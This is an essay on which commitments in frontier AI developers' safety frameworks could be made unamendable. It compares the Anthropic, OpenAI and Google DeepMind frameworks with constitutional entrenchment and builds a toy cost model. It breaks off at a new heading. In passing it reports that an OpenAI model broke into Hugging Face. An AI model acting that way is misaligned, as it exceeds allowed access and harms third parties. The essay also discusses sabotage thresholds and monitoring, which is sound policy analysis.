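# Which commitments in frontier AI safety frameworks could be made unamendable

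## What safety frameworks are, and what it means to make a rule unamendable

A frontier AI safety framework is a public document in which a developer of the most capable AI models explains how it will look for severe risks in those models and what it will do when it finds them. Most frameworks cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that speed up AI research itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on AI safety, to publish frameworks of this kind. Twelve companies had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison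 by METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

The companies wrote their own safety frameworks and can rewrite them. The question is whether they should give up that freedom for any of the commitments, and if so, which ones.

### One commitment in detail

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, centres on a table. Each row lists something a model might be able to do, what Anthropic plans to do in that case, and what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should do. One row covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. This is a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger protection once a model reaches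 it.

Developers then use evaluations, meaning tests of what a model can do, to judge whether a particular model fits the description. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, Anthropic ran uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps novices. METR reports that Anthropic also tested how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen and how accurately it answered a public set of biology questions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes similar tests, which cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to the release. OpenAI sets in advance the score on its automated tests that would indicate that a model has crossed a threshold. But it treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's ability, and an internal group of its leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the evidence as a whole. Anthropic commits to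 even less in version 3.4 of its framework, where it says that it cannot yet specify in any detail which evaluations will settle the question. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold therefore still takes human judgement, even if the developer has made the threshold's wording unamendable.

For the weapons row, Anthropic's safeguards are classifiers (separate models that screen for dangerous requests and answers), controlled exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and a set of security controls. It calls these its ASL-3 protections, short for AI Safety Level 3. The row is an if-then commitment: if a model reaches the threshold, the named safeguards will be in place. Anthropic adds that the specifics may change but that it will keep the measures equally or more robust over time. That looks a little like a rule against backsliding, but Anthropic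 can replace the document that contains it.

The details of a commitment, such as a threshold's wording, a test or a time interval, are its parameters, and they change a good deal. In March 2025, Anthropic added a higher weapons threshold for models that could substantially help the programmes of moderately resourced states (Anthropic, 2026). In May 2026, it revised its threshold for novel weapons to track the danger better. The threshold now concerns models that a well-resourced team could use in place of one of the world's few leading specialists. Footnotes define "few" (for example, hundreds), "well-resourced" (for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes) and the point of comparison (a world with only the best AI models of 2023). The older wording also covered radiological and nuclear weapons, while the current wording names only chemical and biological ones. OpenAI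 measures its own threshold for help to novices against the tools available in 2021. There are arguments for either year, and the if-then form is the same whichever one a developer picks.

### The versions in force

| Developer | Framework | Latest version | Date | Earlier versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 8 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2 (rewrite announced August 2026) | 15 April 2025 | 1 |
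| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1 (possibly superseded) | 17 April 2026 | 3 |

Two of these rows need a caveat. Google DeepMind listed 3.1 as its newest version at the end of July 2026, but a successor may well exist. In September, *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Google had added tracked tiers below its red lines for weapons and misalignment and had raised the required security level for three kinds of dangerous capability. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, has separate assessments for "CCL", Google's critical capability levels, and for "TCL", a label that fits the new tiers.

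The only version before version 2 is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting version 2, and no replacement appears to have come out by 18 November. On that date, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new processes such as safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. OpenAI also maintains a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with its own update procedure.

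Anthropic has published nine versions of its safety framework in under three years, five of them between February and July 2026. The number alone is not evidence of bad faith, because a developer can revise a framework to tighten it as well as to loosen it. One of the 2026 revisions only clarified a definition, and another gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, the power to approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers.

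### The author of the promise can change it

METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks and found only three in all of them: deployment safeguards, some form of accountability, and a policy for updating the framework. Nine had capability thresholds, so more frameworks provide for their own revision than set thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI have both called their frameworks living documents, with good reason. Nobody in 2023 knew how to test whether a model could help build a weapon, and a company that had locked in its tests from that year would now be running bad ones.

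A promise about dangerous models is easy to keep while no model is dangerous. It becomes harder to keep when a model nears the threshold, and at that point the company that owes the safeguards can also rewrite the promise. The best-known case is Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026, which dropped its unconditional promise to pause, but smaller rewrites show more clearly how this happens.

The first version of Anthropic's framework required the company to evaluate its models every three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late. The next version extended the interval to six months, which Anthropic said it did because rushing makes testing worse. The delay did no harm and the reason is plausible, but the company still loosened a rule after breaking it.

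On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders. The requirement took effect eight days later, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the ASL-3 protections. Anthropic described the change as minor, but it was a weakening, meaning a revision that lets a developer do something the earlier version forbade or skip something it required.

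OpenAI's case is more ambiguous. Version 2 of its framework, from April 2025, has a top level called Critical, at which OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI wrote that month that it had no such model and expected to update the framework before it did. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026, after concluding that its unreleased model Astra might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks and after another of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, although it had not yet replaced the April 2025 framework. Meanwhile, it had paused some training and added monitoring that requires about 20% more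 computing power. A company can evidently become more cautious while rewriting its framework at a moment of danger, but until the new text is public, nobody can tell whether this rewrite strengthens or weakens the framework.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research, which concerns a doubling in the pace of AI progress. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based this determination on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Anthropic's safeguard plans for that threshold now apply, though it can still reword them. They include logs of all critical development work, systematic checks on how its models behave, and outside review of its risk reports.

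A developer knows most about a threshold when a model is close to it. That makes it a good time to correct the threshold honestly, but an equally good time to change it for self-serving reasons. An outsider who sees only the new text often cannot tell which happened.

### How constitutions put rules beyond amendment

Constitutions have a similar problem, since the legislature a constitution restrains usually has a large part in amending it. Lawyers use "entrenchment" for any device that makes a rule harder to change than ordinary rules. Germany and India both have constitutional rules that no amendment may change, though they established them in different ways.

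Germany's parliament can amend the Basic Law, the constitution of 1949, with two thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the elected chamber, and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, where the federal states sit. But Article 79(3) lists matters that no amendment may affect: the division of the federation into states, the participation of the states in principle in legislation, and the principles laid down in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity, and Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state in which law binds the government. The drafters had in mind the events of 1933, when the Reichstag, by the two-thirds vote that the constitution then required, gave Hitler's government the power to legislate.

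The list is short, and most of it concerns principles. German legislators have amended the Basic Law more than sixty times without removing anything on it. The Federal Constitutional Court can test an amendment against Article 79(3) but has never struck one down on that ground. Its judges have disagreed about which amendments the article forbids. In 1970, three dissented when the court upheld an amendment that let the state tap telephones without review by the ordinary courts.

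India's constitution has no such list. Article 368 gives Parliament the power to amend, and in the early 1970s Parliament claimed that this power covered every provision, including fundamental rights. Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery, had challenged land-reform laws in the state of Kerala, and his case tested that claim. On 24 April 1973 the Supreme Court held, by seven judges to six, that Parliament may amend any article but may not alter the constitution's basic structure. The majority relied largely on the idea that amending something means changing it without destroying it. These judges disagreed about what the basic structure contains. Chief Justice Sikri listed the supremacy of the constitution, republican and democratic government, secularism, the separation of powers and federalism, while other judges gave different lists. In 1976 Parliament passed an amendment declaring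 that its power had no limit, and the court struck that down in 1980 in *Minerva Mills*.

Everyone can read a written list in advance to see what is off limits, but the list covers only what its drafters foresaw. Judges who infer a protected core can respond to an attack that nobody foresaw, but people learn what the core contains one lawsuit at a time. A written list is the only real option for a company policy, because the Indian method needs judges with the authority to infer the core.

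### From ordinary rules to unamendable ones

Rules can be entrenched, or made hard to change, to different degrees. The body that made an ordinary rule can change it by its usual procedure, as when a legislature repeals a statute by simple majority or a manager rewrites an office policy. Other rules require a harder procedure, such as a larger majority, a waiting period, a second vote after an election, or the consent of whoever the rule protects. Under Article V of the United States Constitution, for example, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. If a rule is unamendable, the document that contains it provides no procedure for changing it. A rule can also be unamendable for a limited time, as when Article V barred any amendment before 1808 to the clause that protected the import of enslaved people.

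An unamendable core is the part of a document that its own amendment procedure may not change. It can still lapse with the rest of the document. Article 79(3) of the Basic Law bars ordinary amendments from removing democracy or human dignity, but under Article 146 the whole Basic Law lapses on the day a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect.

A safety framework could occupy any of these positions. Today the companies' own executives and boards approve changes, which puts most commitments near the bottom. Requiring a notice period or an outside body's consent would move them up. Nobody appears to have published a proposal to give a framework an unamendable core, so applying the constitutional idea to these documents is a new argument, and it must account for several differences between constitutions and frameworks.

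The most obvious difference is that there is no court to strike down changes. Article 79(3) has force because judges can declare an amendment void, but no judge can void version 3.5 of a company's policy for departing from version 3.4. Statutes partly make up for this. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also lists New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that build on these documents. But under the California law the developer still writes the text. Anthropic also addresses legal requirements that go beyond its policy in separate compliance documents, so a legal duty may apply to a different text from the one that contains its well-known promises.

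Safety frameworks also differ from constitutions in having no electorate. A constitution's unamendable core protects a people against its own temporary majorities and draws its authority from that people. The public that a safety framework is supposed to protect has no vote on it, so an unamendable commitment would lack that source of authority. But the standard objection to unamendable rules, that the dead should not bind the living, also has much less force here, because a company's future management is not a sovereign people and nobody loses democratic rights if earlier management binds it. The remaining objection is that a mistake in an unamendable clause stays there, and people are still learning fast about AI risk.

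The most important difference is that a developer adopts its framework voluntarily. Anthropic describes its policy as a voluntary framework, and a company that can choose to have a policy can also choose to drop it. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound." For an unamendable clause to bind a developer as Article 79(3) binds the Bundestag, someone else would need the power to enforce it through a contract, a corporate charter or a statute. Otherwise, the developer can always withdraw the whole document and publish another. The clause would still discourage this, because the company would find it hard to present the deletion of a rule it had declared permanent as a routine update.

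## How to test whether a commitment should be beyond amendment

Making a commitment unamendable prevents a developer from dropping a good rule under pressure, but also from fixing a bad one. The balance between these effects varies, so a developer has to decide separately for each commitment. Lawyers and political theorists have debated the same trade-off in constitutions for more than two centuries, and political scientists now have relevant data on several hundred constitutions. None of them writes about company policies, but their arguments suggest five questions to ask about any commitment in a safety framework.

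### Why bind a later decision-maker

The social theorist Jon Elster took his model of self-binding from Homer. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, knows that their song will make him steer onto the rocks, and has his crew tie him to the mast. The plan works because he can predict when the temptation will come and what it will make him want. It also needs the crew, because he could untie knots he had tied himself. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster withdrew part of the analogy, arguing that people who write constitutions are mostly trying to bind others, such as their opponents or later majorities. Both descriptions fit a safety framework, since an executive who signs a pause pledge in a calm year may distrust her own later judgement or her successor's.

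A constitutional amendment has the same rank as the rest of the constitution, so it is hard to see how one could be unconstitutional. In *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* and his book *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017), the legal scholar Yaniv Roznai argues that the people who make a constitution delegate a limited power of amendment to the legislature, which may not use it to destroy what the people made. On his account, the people themselves remain free to make a new constitution. Adrienne Stone, in a short essay on the book with the same title, objects that an argument of this form cannot fully justify the doctrine as Roznai develops it.

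Applied to a company, Roznai's argument supports the fairly modest claim that a board can reserve the power to change certain clauses of a safety framework, because it delegates the framework's upkeep to executives. The argument gives no reason why the board itself should be unable to change those clauses, and it does not help identify which clauses to reserve.

*Tiered Constitutional Design* (Dixon and Landau, 2018) is more useful for choosing which clauses to protect. Dixon and Landau argue that a constitution should make most of its provisions fairly easy to amend and protect a small core more strongly. They prefer this to making every provision moderately hard to amend, which in a safety framework would make it tedious to correct a test interval and still too easy to drop a central promise. They find that enforcement is often imperfect, and call the higher tier a "speed bump" or deterrent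 against destabilising change. Drafters often protect the wrong things, leave gaps that a determined government can use, or set the higher hurdle too low to deter anyone.

Dixon later argued in *Justification by constitution and tiered constitutional design?* (2024) that entrenchment suits norms that protect a minimum core of democracy better than it suits ordinary constitutional norms. Citizens reasonably disagree about ordinary norms, but there is far less room for reasonable disagreement about the minimum core, so entrenching it overrides fewer reasonable objections. Few claims about AI risk would pass the test of leaving so little room for reasonable disagreement today, and most of those that would are very general.

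Easy amendment can also make political actors less willing to negotiate compromises, as Dixon notes in a 2022 post on the law blog Balkinization. They have little reason to make concessions for a bargain that the other side can undo next year. A regulator or rival developer asked to give something up in return for an easily amended safety commitment has the same reason to hesitate.

### Why leave the rule open

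In September 1789, Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any moment would be dead in about nineteen years, and concluded that every constitution and law should lapse after that time. Madison replied that a government renewed so often would lose the respect that comes with age, and that the living owe the dead something for the improvements they inherit.

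Only the part of Jefferson's objection about knowledge applies to a company. Anyone who revises a framework in 2026 knows things about AI models that its drafters in 2023 could not have known.

In *Democracy and Legal Change* (2007), the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg argues that democracies need to be able to change their laws because citizens make mistakes, and that entrenchment treats one generation's judgement as infallible. She also argues that entrenchment seldom stops change but moves it from legislators, who vote in public, to judges, who alter the meaning of a rule while its words stay the same. Thomas Merrill has a similar worry in *Interpreting an Unamendable Text* (2018). He wants to steer people who seek legal change away from reinterpreting texts that nobody can amend and towards ordinary legislation, which later legislators can amend.

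This objection is more damaging for safety frameworks than the complaint about the dead ruling the living. A company has no judges, so the people the text restrains also interpret it. They may settle its meaning without outsiders knowing, whereas a public amendment leaves a record.

A framework could also leave every commitment open to amendment and rely on procedure for protection. Richard Albert argues in *America's Amoral Constitution* that the United States does this. Its constitution sets a procedure for amendment but no moral test of the result, so any rule in it can be changed. Albert sees this as both the source of the constitution's popular legitimacy and the greatest threat to the liberal democratic principles that people associate with it. A developer following this model could make any change to its framework, provided that it gave notice, published its reasons and obtained an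 outside body's consent.

A strict amendment procedure can make a rule unamendable even if nobody intended that. *The Constructive Unamendability of the U.S. Constitution* distinguishes rules that a text declares unamendable from rules that become so in practice because the bodies that must agree to change them are in permanent stalemate. Similarly, if a framework required an outside panel's consent to change its parameters and the panel could not reach a decision, the parameters could not be changed.

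Declaring a text permanent does not make it so. Albert gave an early example in *Made to Be Broken*, an interview with Leviton. The Fundamental Constitutions of Carolina, a 1669 document attributed to John Locke, was written to be unamendable, though historians dispute how much of it was his work. The colony's proprietors, who had issued the document, revised it several times, and it never took full effect.

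### What the data on constitutions show

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, tried to record every new constitution, amendment and suspension from 1789 to 2006 in all independent states except the United Kingdom. They counted 792 constitutional systems, 192 of them still in force. They called a change an amendment if it followed the constitution's own procedure and a replacement if it didn't.

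Constitutions tend to be short-lived. Their average lifespan was 17 years, and about 7% lasted less than two. By the paper's estimates, half end within 18 years and only 19% last 50. In their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), the same three researchers put the median lifespan at 19 years, which is also the lifespan Jefferson proposed for constitutions.

The 2007 paper also estimated how the difficulty of amendment affects survival. The researchers measured difficulty by estimating how much each feature of an amendment procedure, such as the size of the majority or the number of bodies that must agree, changes the yearly chance of an amendment when other conditions are average. They did not simply count amendments, because the upheavals that produce amendments also produce new constitutions. They put the result into a survival model, which estimates the risk that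 a constitution dies in a given year, together with wars, coups, changes of regime, wealth and ethnic division. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of reaching the age of fifty, compared with 13% for one a standard deviation harder to amend.

That is a very large difference, but the researchers filled gaps in their data with yearly averages, which can make weak results look firmer, and countries with calm politics may simply be the ones that choose easy amendment rules. The 2009 book also found that extremely flexible constitutions were at greater risk of replacement than moderately flexible ones. The political scientist George Tsebelis doubts this last finding. In *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (2021), he objects that the book measures flexibility partly by how often constitutions are amended, and that it mixes democracies with dictatorships,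 where a constitution may have no effect. Among the democratic constitutions over a century old in his own data, three are hard to amend (the United States, Canada and Austria) and six are easy (the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg, Norway, New Zealand and Great Britain). He warns that such a list cannot show how long a constitution will last.

In the paper's explanation for the pattern, a ruler who wants more power than the constitution gives them can amend it or throw it out, and the harder it is to amend, the more attractive throwing it out becomes. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election, and in 1937 he declared it void. From the 1990s on, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia who faced the same obstacle got their term limits lifted by amendment, and their constitutions survived.

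The term limits in those three countries did not survive. The study measures how long a constitution lasts, and a long-lived constitution may have lost the rule that mattered. Someone choosing what to protect in a safety framework cares whether the rule survives, so the 70% and 13% figures are not a straightforward argument for keeping everything flexible. They are some evidence that a developer who makes too much of its framework unamendable will eventually discard the whole framework. Mexico kept both its 1917 constitution and its ban on presidential re-election, which Elkins and colleagues attribute to the document's great legitimacy.

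Scholars also dispute whether amendment rules have any effect. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton examined about 790 past and present constitutions and found that the formal difficulty of amendment hardly predicts how often countries amend. A better predictor was amendment culture, their term for a country's shared attitudes to changing its constitution, which they measured by how often the country had amended its previous one. Albert also doubts that anyone can rank constitutions by reading their amendment clauses, and complains that such rankings neglect amendment culture, according to a 2020 Balkinization discussion of his book.

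Tsebelis replies that past amendment rates are a poor measure of culture, and that including them among the predictors overstates the importance of habit and understates that of rules. He built an index of amendment difficulty for 94 democracies, counting every actor whose agreement an amendment needs, and asked experts to rate how significant each country's amendments were. Strict rules made significant amendments rare, but whether they happened under loose rules depended on politics. The link between rules and amendments grew stronger as he narrowed the analysis to the most important amendments. His book *Changing the Rules* extends the work to more than 100 democracies.

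Tsebelis seems to have the stronger statistical argument, but his result may not carry over to companies. He left out dictatorships because a constitution that rulers can ignore does not explain what they do. A safety framework that no outsider can enforce looks more like the cases he excluded. A developer's culture may then matter more than the clause, and a developer used to revising its framework every few months will probably find it natural to revise an "unamendable" part too.

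Norway's constitution was 200 years old in 2014, when only 14 of some 900 national constitutions had ever reached 100, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014). Ginsburg and Melton attribute its age to how easy it is to change. But amending it takes years, because anyone who wants an amendment must propose it shortly after one general election, and parliament can vote on it only after the next. This delay tests whether people still want the change.

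### Five questions to ask of a commitment

1. Does the reason for the rule survive new evidence about risk?
2. Does pressure to drop the rule peak when the rule binds?
3. Can an outsider see a breach?
4. What does it cost if the rule proves wrong?
5. Can a developer keep the rule in form and empty it in substance?

The question about evidence comes from Jefferson and Schwartzberg on one side and Dixon on the other. Researchers might discover that a model can help with weapons in a way nobody tested for, or that a feared ability is harmless. Either discovery could make a fixed pass mark on a particular biology test pointless, but it would still make sense to require a developer to write down its reasons before it releases a model. The more a rule resembles a prediction about AI, the worse it does on this question.

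Pressure matters because a developer, like Ulysses before he reached the Sirens, can bind itself in advance against a temptation it expects. Some rules, such as one on how to format safety documents, are about equally burdensome every year, so nobody will be especially tempted to drop them at a difficult moment, and ordinary revision is good enough. A promise about dangerous models needs protection because its burden comes all at once, and the developer will reconsider it when its judgement is least reliable.

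If no court enforces a rule, its force depends on whether outsiders can see a breach. Elkins and colleagues point out that constitutions also lack an external guarantor to make a government obey. A citizen who objects alone takes a risk and achieves nothing, and people act together only if they agree that a violation has happened. A written rule helps by defining the violation in advance, so that everyone can expect others to recognise it. Employees, customers, journalists and regulators are in a similar position towards a developer. They can check whether it kept the commitment "We will publish a report before release", but not "We will take appropriate care", so making the second unamendable would add nothing.

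A rule that is too strict wastes money and delays useful products, which a developer may survive for a long time. But a rule that requires an outdated safeguard, or makes the developer assign security staff to the wrong threat, can increase the danger it was meant to reduce. So rules that forbid something but leave open how to comply are usually safer to make unamendable than rules that prescribe a method.

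The last question, which draws on Schwartzberg and on Dixon and Landau's criticisms of drafting, is whether the developer could weaken the commitment without amending it. Suppose an unamendable clause forbids releasing a dangerous model without "adequate safeguards", but an ordinary clause defines "adequate". The developer can change what the protected clause requires by rewriting the definition. It can also keep a required review but give the reviewers two days and no documents. Testers can find these routes by reading the commitment as a hostile lawyer would and listing every word whose meaning the developer controls.

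Two of these questions conflict, because abstract wording survives new evidence best but makes it harder for an outsider to tell when a developer has broken the commitment. Abstract wording is also the easiest to empty of meaning. Dixon and Landau observe that drafters tend to write the most protected provisions in abstract terms and the flexible ones in detail. Contiades and Fotiadou (2019) describe the core of a constitution as caught between the need for fixity and the need for adaptation. Few commitments are both general enough to last and specific enough to check, so a short unamendable core is more likely to be a good one.

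A commitment belongs in the unamendable core if it does well on all five tests. If it falls short on the evidence or the consequences of error, a softer protection, such as a delay before amendments take effect, usually fits better. If outsiders cannot see a breach, or the developer can strip the rule of its effect, the commitment should be rewritten before it is made unamendable.

### Comparing the costs

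A small model with invented numbers shows how these answers combine. Suppose that each year there is a 0.2 probability that a developer will weaken a commitment under pressure, and that this would do 10 units of harm. Suppose also that there is a 0.3 probability that the commitment will need an honest correction, and that being unable to make it would do 4 units of harm.

With no protection, the developer can make both corrections and weakenings, and the expected harm is 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 a year. If the commitment is unamendable, the developer can make neither, and the expected harm is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 a year. Suppose a compulsory delay between announcing a change and making it stops 70% of weakenings, because the rush to release often passes, and makes 20% of corrections come too late to help. The remaining weakenings then add 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.6 and the lost corrections add 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. The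 total is 0.84 a year, the lowest of the three options.

In the second case, the yearly probability that the commitment needs correcting is only 0.01. Making it unamendable then causes an expected loss of 0.01 × 4 = 0.04, compared with about 0.61 for the delay, which still lets some weakenings through. The third case returns to frequent corrections but raises the loss from each blocked one from 4 to 40, as might happen if the rule locked in a harmful safeguard.

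| Protection | Corrections common (0.3), cost 4 | Corrections rare (0.01), cost 4 | Corrections common (0.3), cost 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Delay | 0.84 | 0.61 | 3.0 |
| Unamendable | 1.2 | 0.04 | 12.0 |

If the figures for weakening and for the delay stay fixed, the best protection depends on x, the probability that a correction is needed multiplied by the harm of blocking it. The expected loss is x with unamendability, 0.6 + 0.2x with the delay, and 2.0 with no protection. Unamendability therefore has the lowest expected loss when x is below 0.75, the delay when x is between 0.75 and 7, and no protection when x is above 7. If the harm of blocking a correction is 4, unamendability makes sense only if the rule needs correcting less than about once in five years, and few parameters in today's frameworks are that stable.

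The model assumes that an unamendable clause always holds, but there is good reason to doubt this from the constitutional record. A developer could get around the clause by reinterpreting it or by replacing the whole document. If it did so in more than about 28% of the cases where it wanted to weaken the clause, the delay would be better than unamendability even in the column where corrections are rare.

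Errors also last longer than a year. If a rule has a 0.3 chance each year of becoming wrong and nobody can correct it, it has a 66% chance of being wrong after three years, and the developer bears the loss every year from then on. A weakening can persist too, but later management or a regulator can reverse it. The model treats both as single yearly losses, so it understates the losses from unamendability for rules that are likely to become wrong over time.

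The two probabilities are probably correlated, since pressure and new evidence both peak when an AI model nears a threshold. A delay would then hold up corrections when they are most urgent. The calculation also assumes that someone can tell a correction from a weakening.

The units don't show who bears each harm. Blocking a correction mostly costs the developer money, at least when the rule is too strict, while weakening a rule mostly puts other people at risk. A company that chose its own numbers would be tempted to set the harm from weakening too low. If that harm includes a small chance of a catastrophe, an average of 10 units a year describes it poorly.

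Lawyers will also ask for softer wording if they expect to live with a clause for decades, so making a commitment unamendable may leave the public with a weaker promise than the amendable one it replaced. Dixon's point about bargaining suggests an opposite effect, since a rival or a government may offer more for a promise that will last. Which effect is larger will depend on whether the developer writes the clause alone or gets something in return.

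## The if-then link between capability and safeguards

Most of a safety framework exists to carry out promises that certain safeguards will be in place if a model can do something dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each rewritten these promises since 2023, and their revisions show which parts developers keep and which they change. The parts they keep are the natural candidates to make unamendable.

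### How the link works

Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay training or release if it needs more time to build them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, explained it a year later in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. The rule is conditional because strong safeguards are expensive, most models do not need them, and people disagree about when, or whether, AI will become dangerous.

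A developer first defines the threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. His example is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

Next, the developer has to find out whether a model has crossed the threshold. The ideal experiment would give determined people without expertise some basic equipment and the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers approximate it, for instance by having volunteers work with a harmless pathogen that poses similar technical problems. More often they use simpler tests, such as questions about biology. These are easier than making a weapon, so a model that does badly is probably far from the threshold, while a model that does well may or may not be near it. A developer can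 allow for this uncertainty with a buffer, meaning it acts when the tests suggest that the threshold is close, before the model has clearly crossed it.

The developer then names the safeguards. In Karnofsky's example, they must reliably keep a determined user from getting the dangerous advice and make it very unlikely that terrorists obtain the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Protecting the weights matters because anyone who has them can undo the training that makes the model refuse.

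Finally, the developer makes its activity depend on the safeguards. If it cannot provide them, it should not release or even store the model, which probably means pausing development when a model gets near the threshold. Without this step, the others would only be a research programme.

Karnofsky thought that people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive could still accept such a rule. Those who expect them soon would get safeguards soon, and those who don't would expect the rule to require little more than some testing. Testers would know what question to answer, companies could plan their hiring, and regulators could later adopt whatever worked. He added that whether a particular commitment is wise depends on the specifics of the risk.

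### Four versions of the link

Karnofsky later led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, according to GovAI. Version 2.2, which it replaced, was close to his 2024 model. Anthropic had called its policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The policy named tiers of safeguards for two levels beyond what Anthropic's models could then do, though GovAI says it never clearly defined the higher standards. A footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

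In version 3.4, Anthropic keeps the thresholds but attaches two sets of consequences to each. The first contains Anthropic's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

How strongly the link still binds Anthropic depends on the capability. For basic chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its present ones. For AI systems that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings, it promises to describe the systems' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports, published every three to six months. It expects to meet its recommended standard for sabotage but doesn't guarantee it, so reporting is the only firm consequence when a model crosses that threshold. Anthropic promises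 to delay a model only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework has two capability levels. At High, OpenAI needs safeguards before it releases a model and security controls while it develops one. At Critical, it needs safeguards during development whether or not it plans a release. Staff put the results of automated tests into a Capabilities Report, which the Safety Advisory Group uses to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. A Safeguards Report then lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work and the remaining risk. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The group recommends release if it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's leadership decides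 whether to release the model.

OpenAI's 2023 rule was more mechanical. As Karnofsky quoted it in his Carnegie Endowment primer, OpenAI could release only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and develop further only those that scored "high" or below. Version 2 also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and that OpenAI says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival.

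Google DeepMind's current if-then link is in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Google sets critical capability levels for severe risks, and "alert thresholds" that should warn it before a model reaches one. Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels for lesser but still significant risks, so the "TCL" assessments in Google's October report on Gemini 4 Argon don't by themselves indicate a newer framework. A model that reaches a critical level for misuse is acceptable if Google judges that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable and if the weights have the recommended security. Google may also "otherwise assess" that weaker security is adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models.

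| Framework | What follows when a model crosses a threshold | What the developer may not do without it | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2 | Safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | Train or release | A rival passes the threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| Anthropic 3.4 | Maintained protections, set projects or a report, depending on the threshold | Usually nothing; delay only in certain competitive situations | Stricter standards are recommendations |
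| OpenAI 2 | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Release at High, develop at Critical | A rival releases a similar system without comparable safeguards |
| Google 3.1 | Safeguards that make the remaining risk acceptable, and recommended security | Release; for security, also develop further | Google judges lower security adequate |

In every version, the developer publishes a description of a dangerous ability, judges whether a model has it, and ties a response to that judgement. The versions differ on whether the developer must carry out the response before going ahead. Anthropic had the strictest condition in 2025 but has since removed most of it, while Google's framework has become slightly more specific. Karnofsky noted in 2024 that Google had left the choice of safeguards for each level to later decisions. Google now recommends a security level for each critical capability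 level, but it still reserves the right to wait until a model reaches a level before choosing specific safeguards.

### From lists of controls to safety arguments

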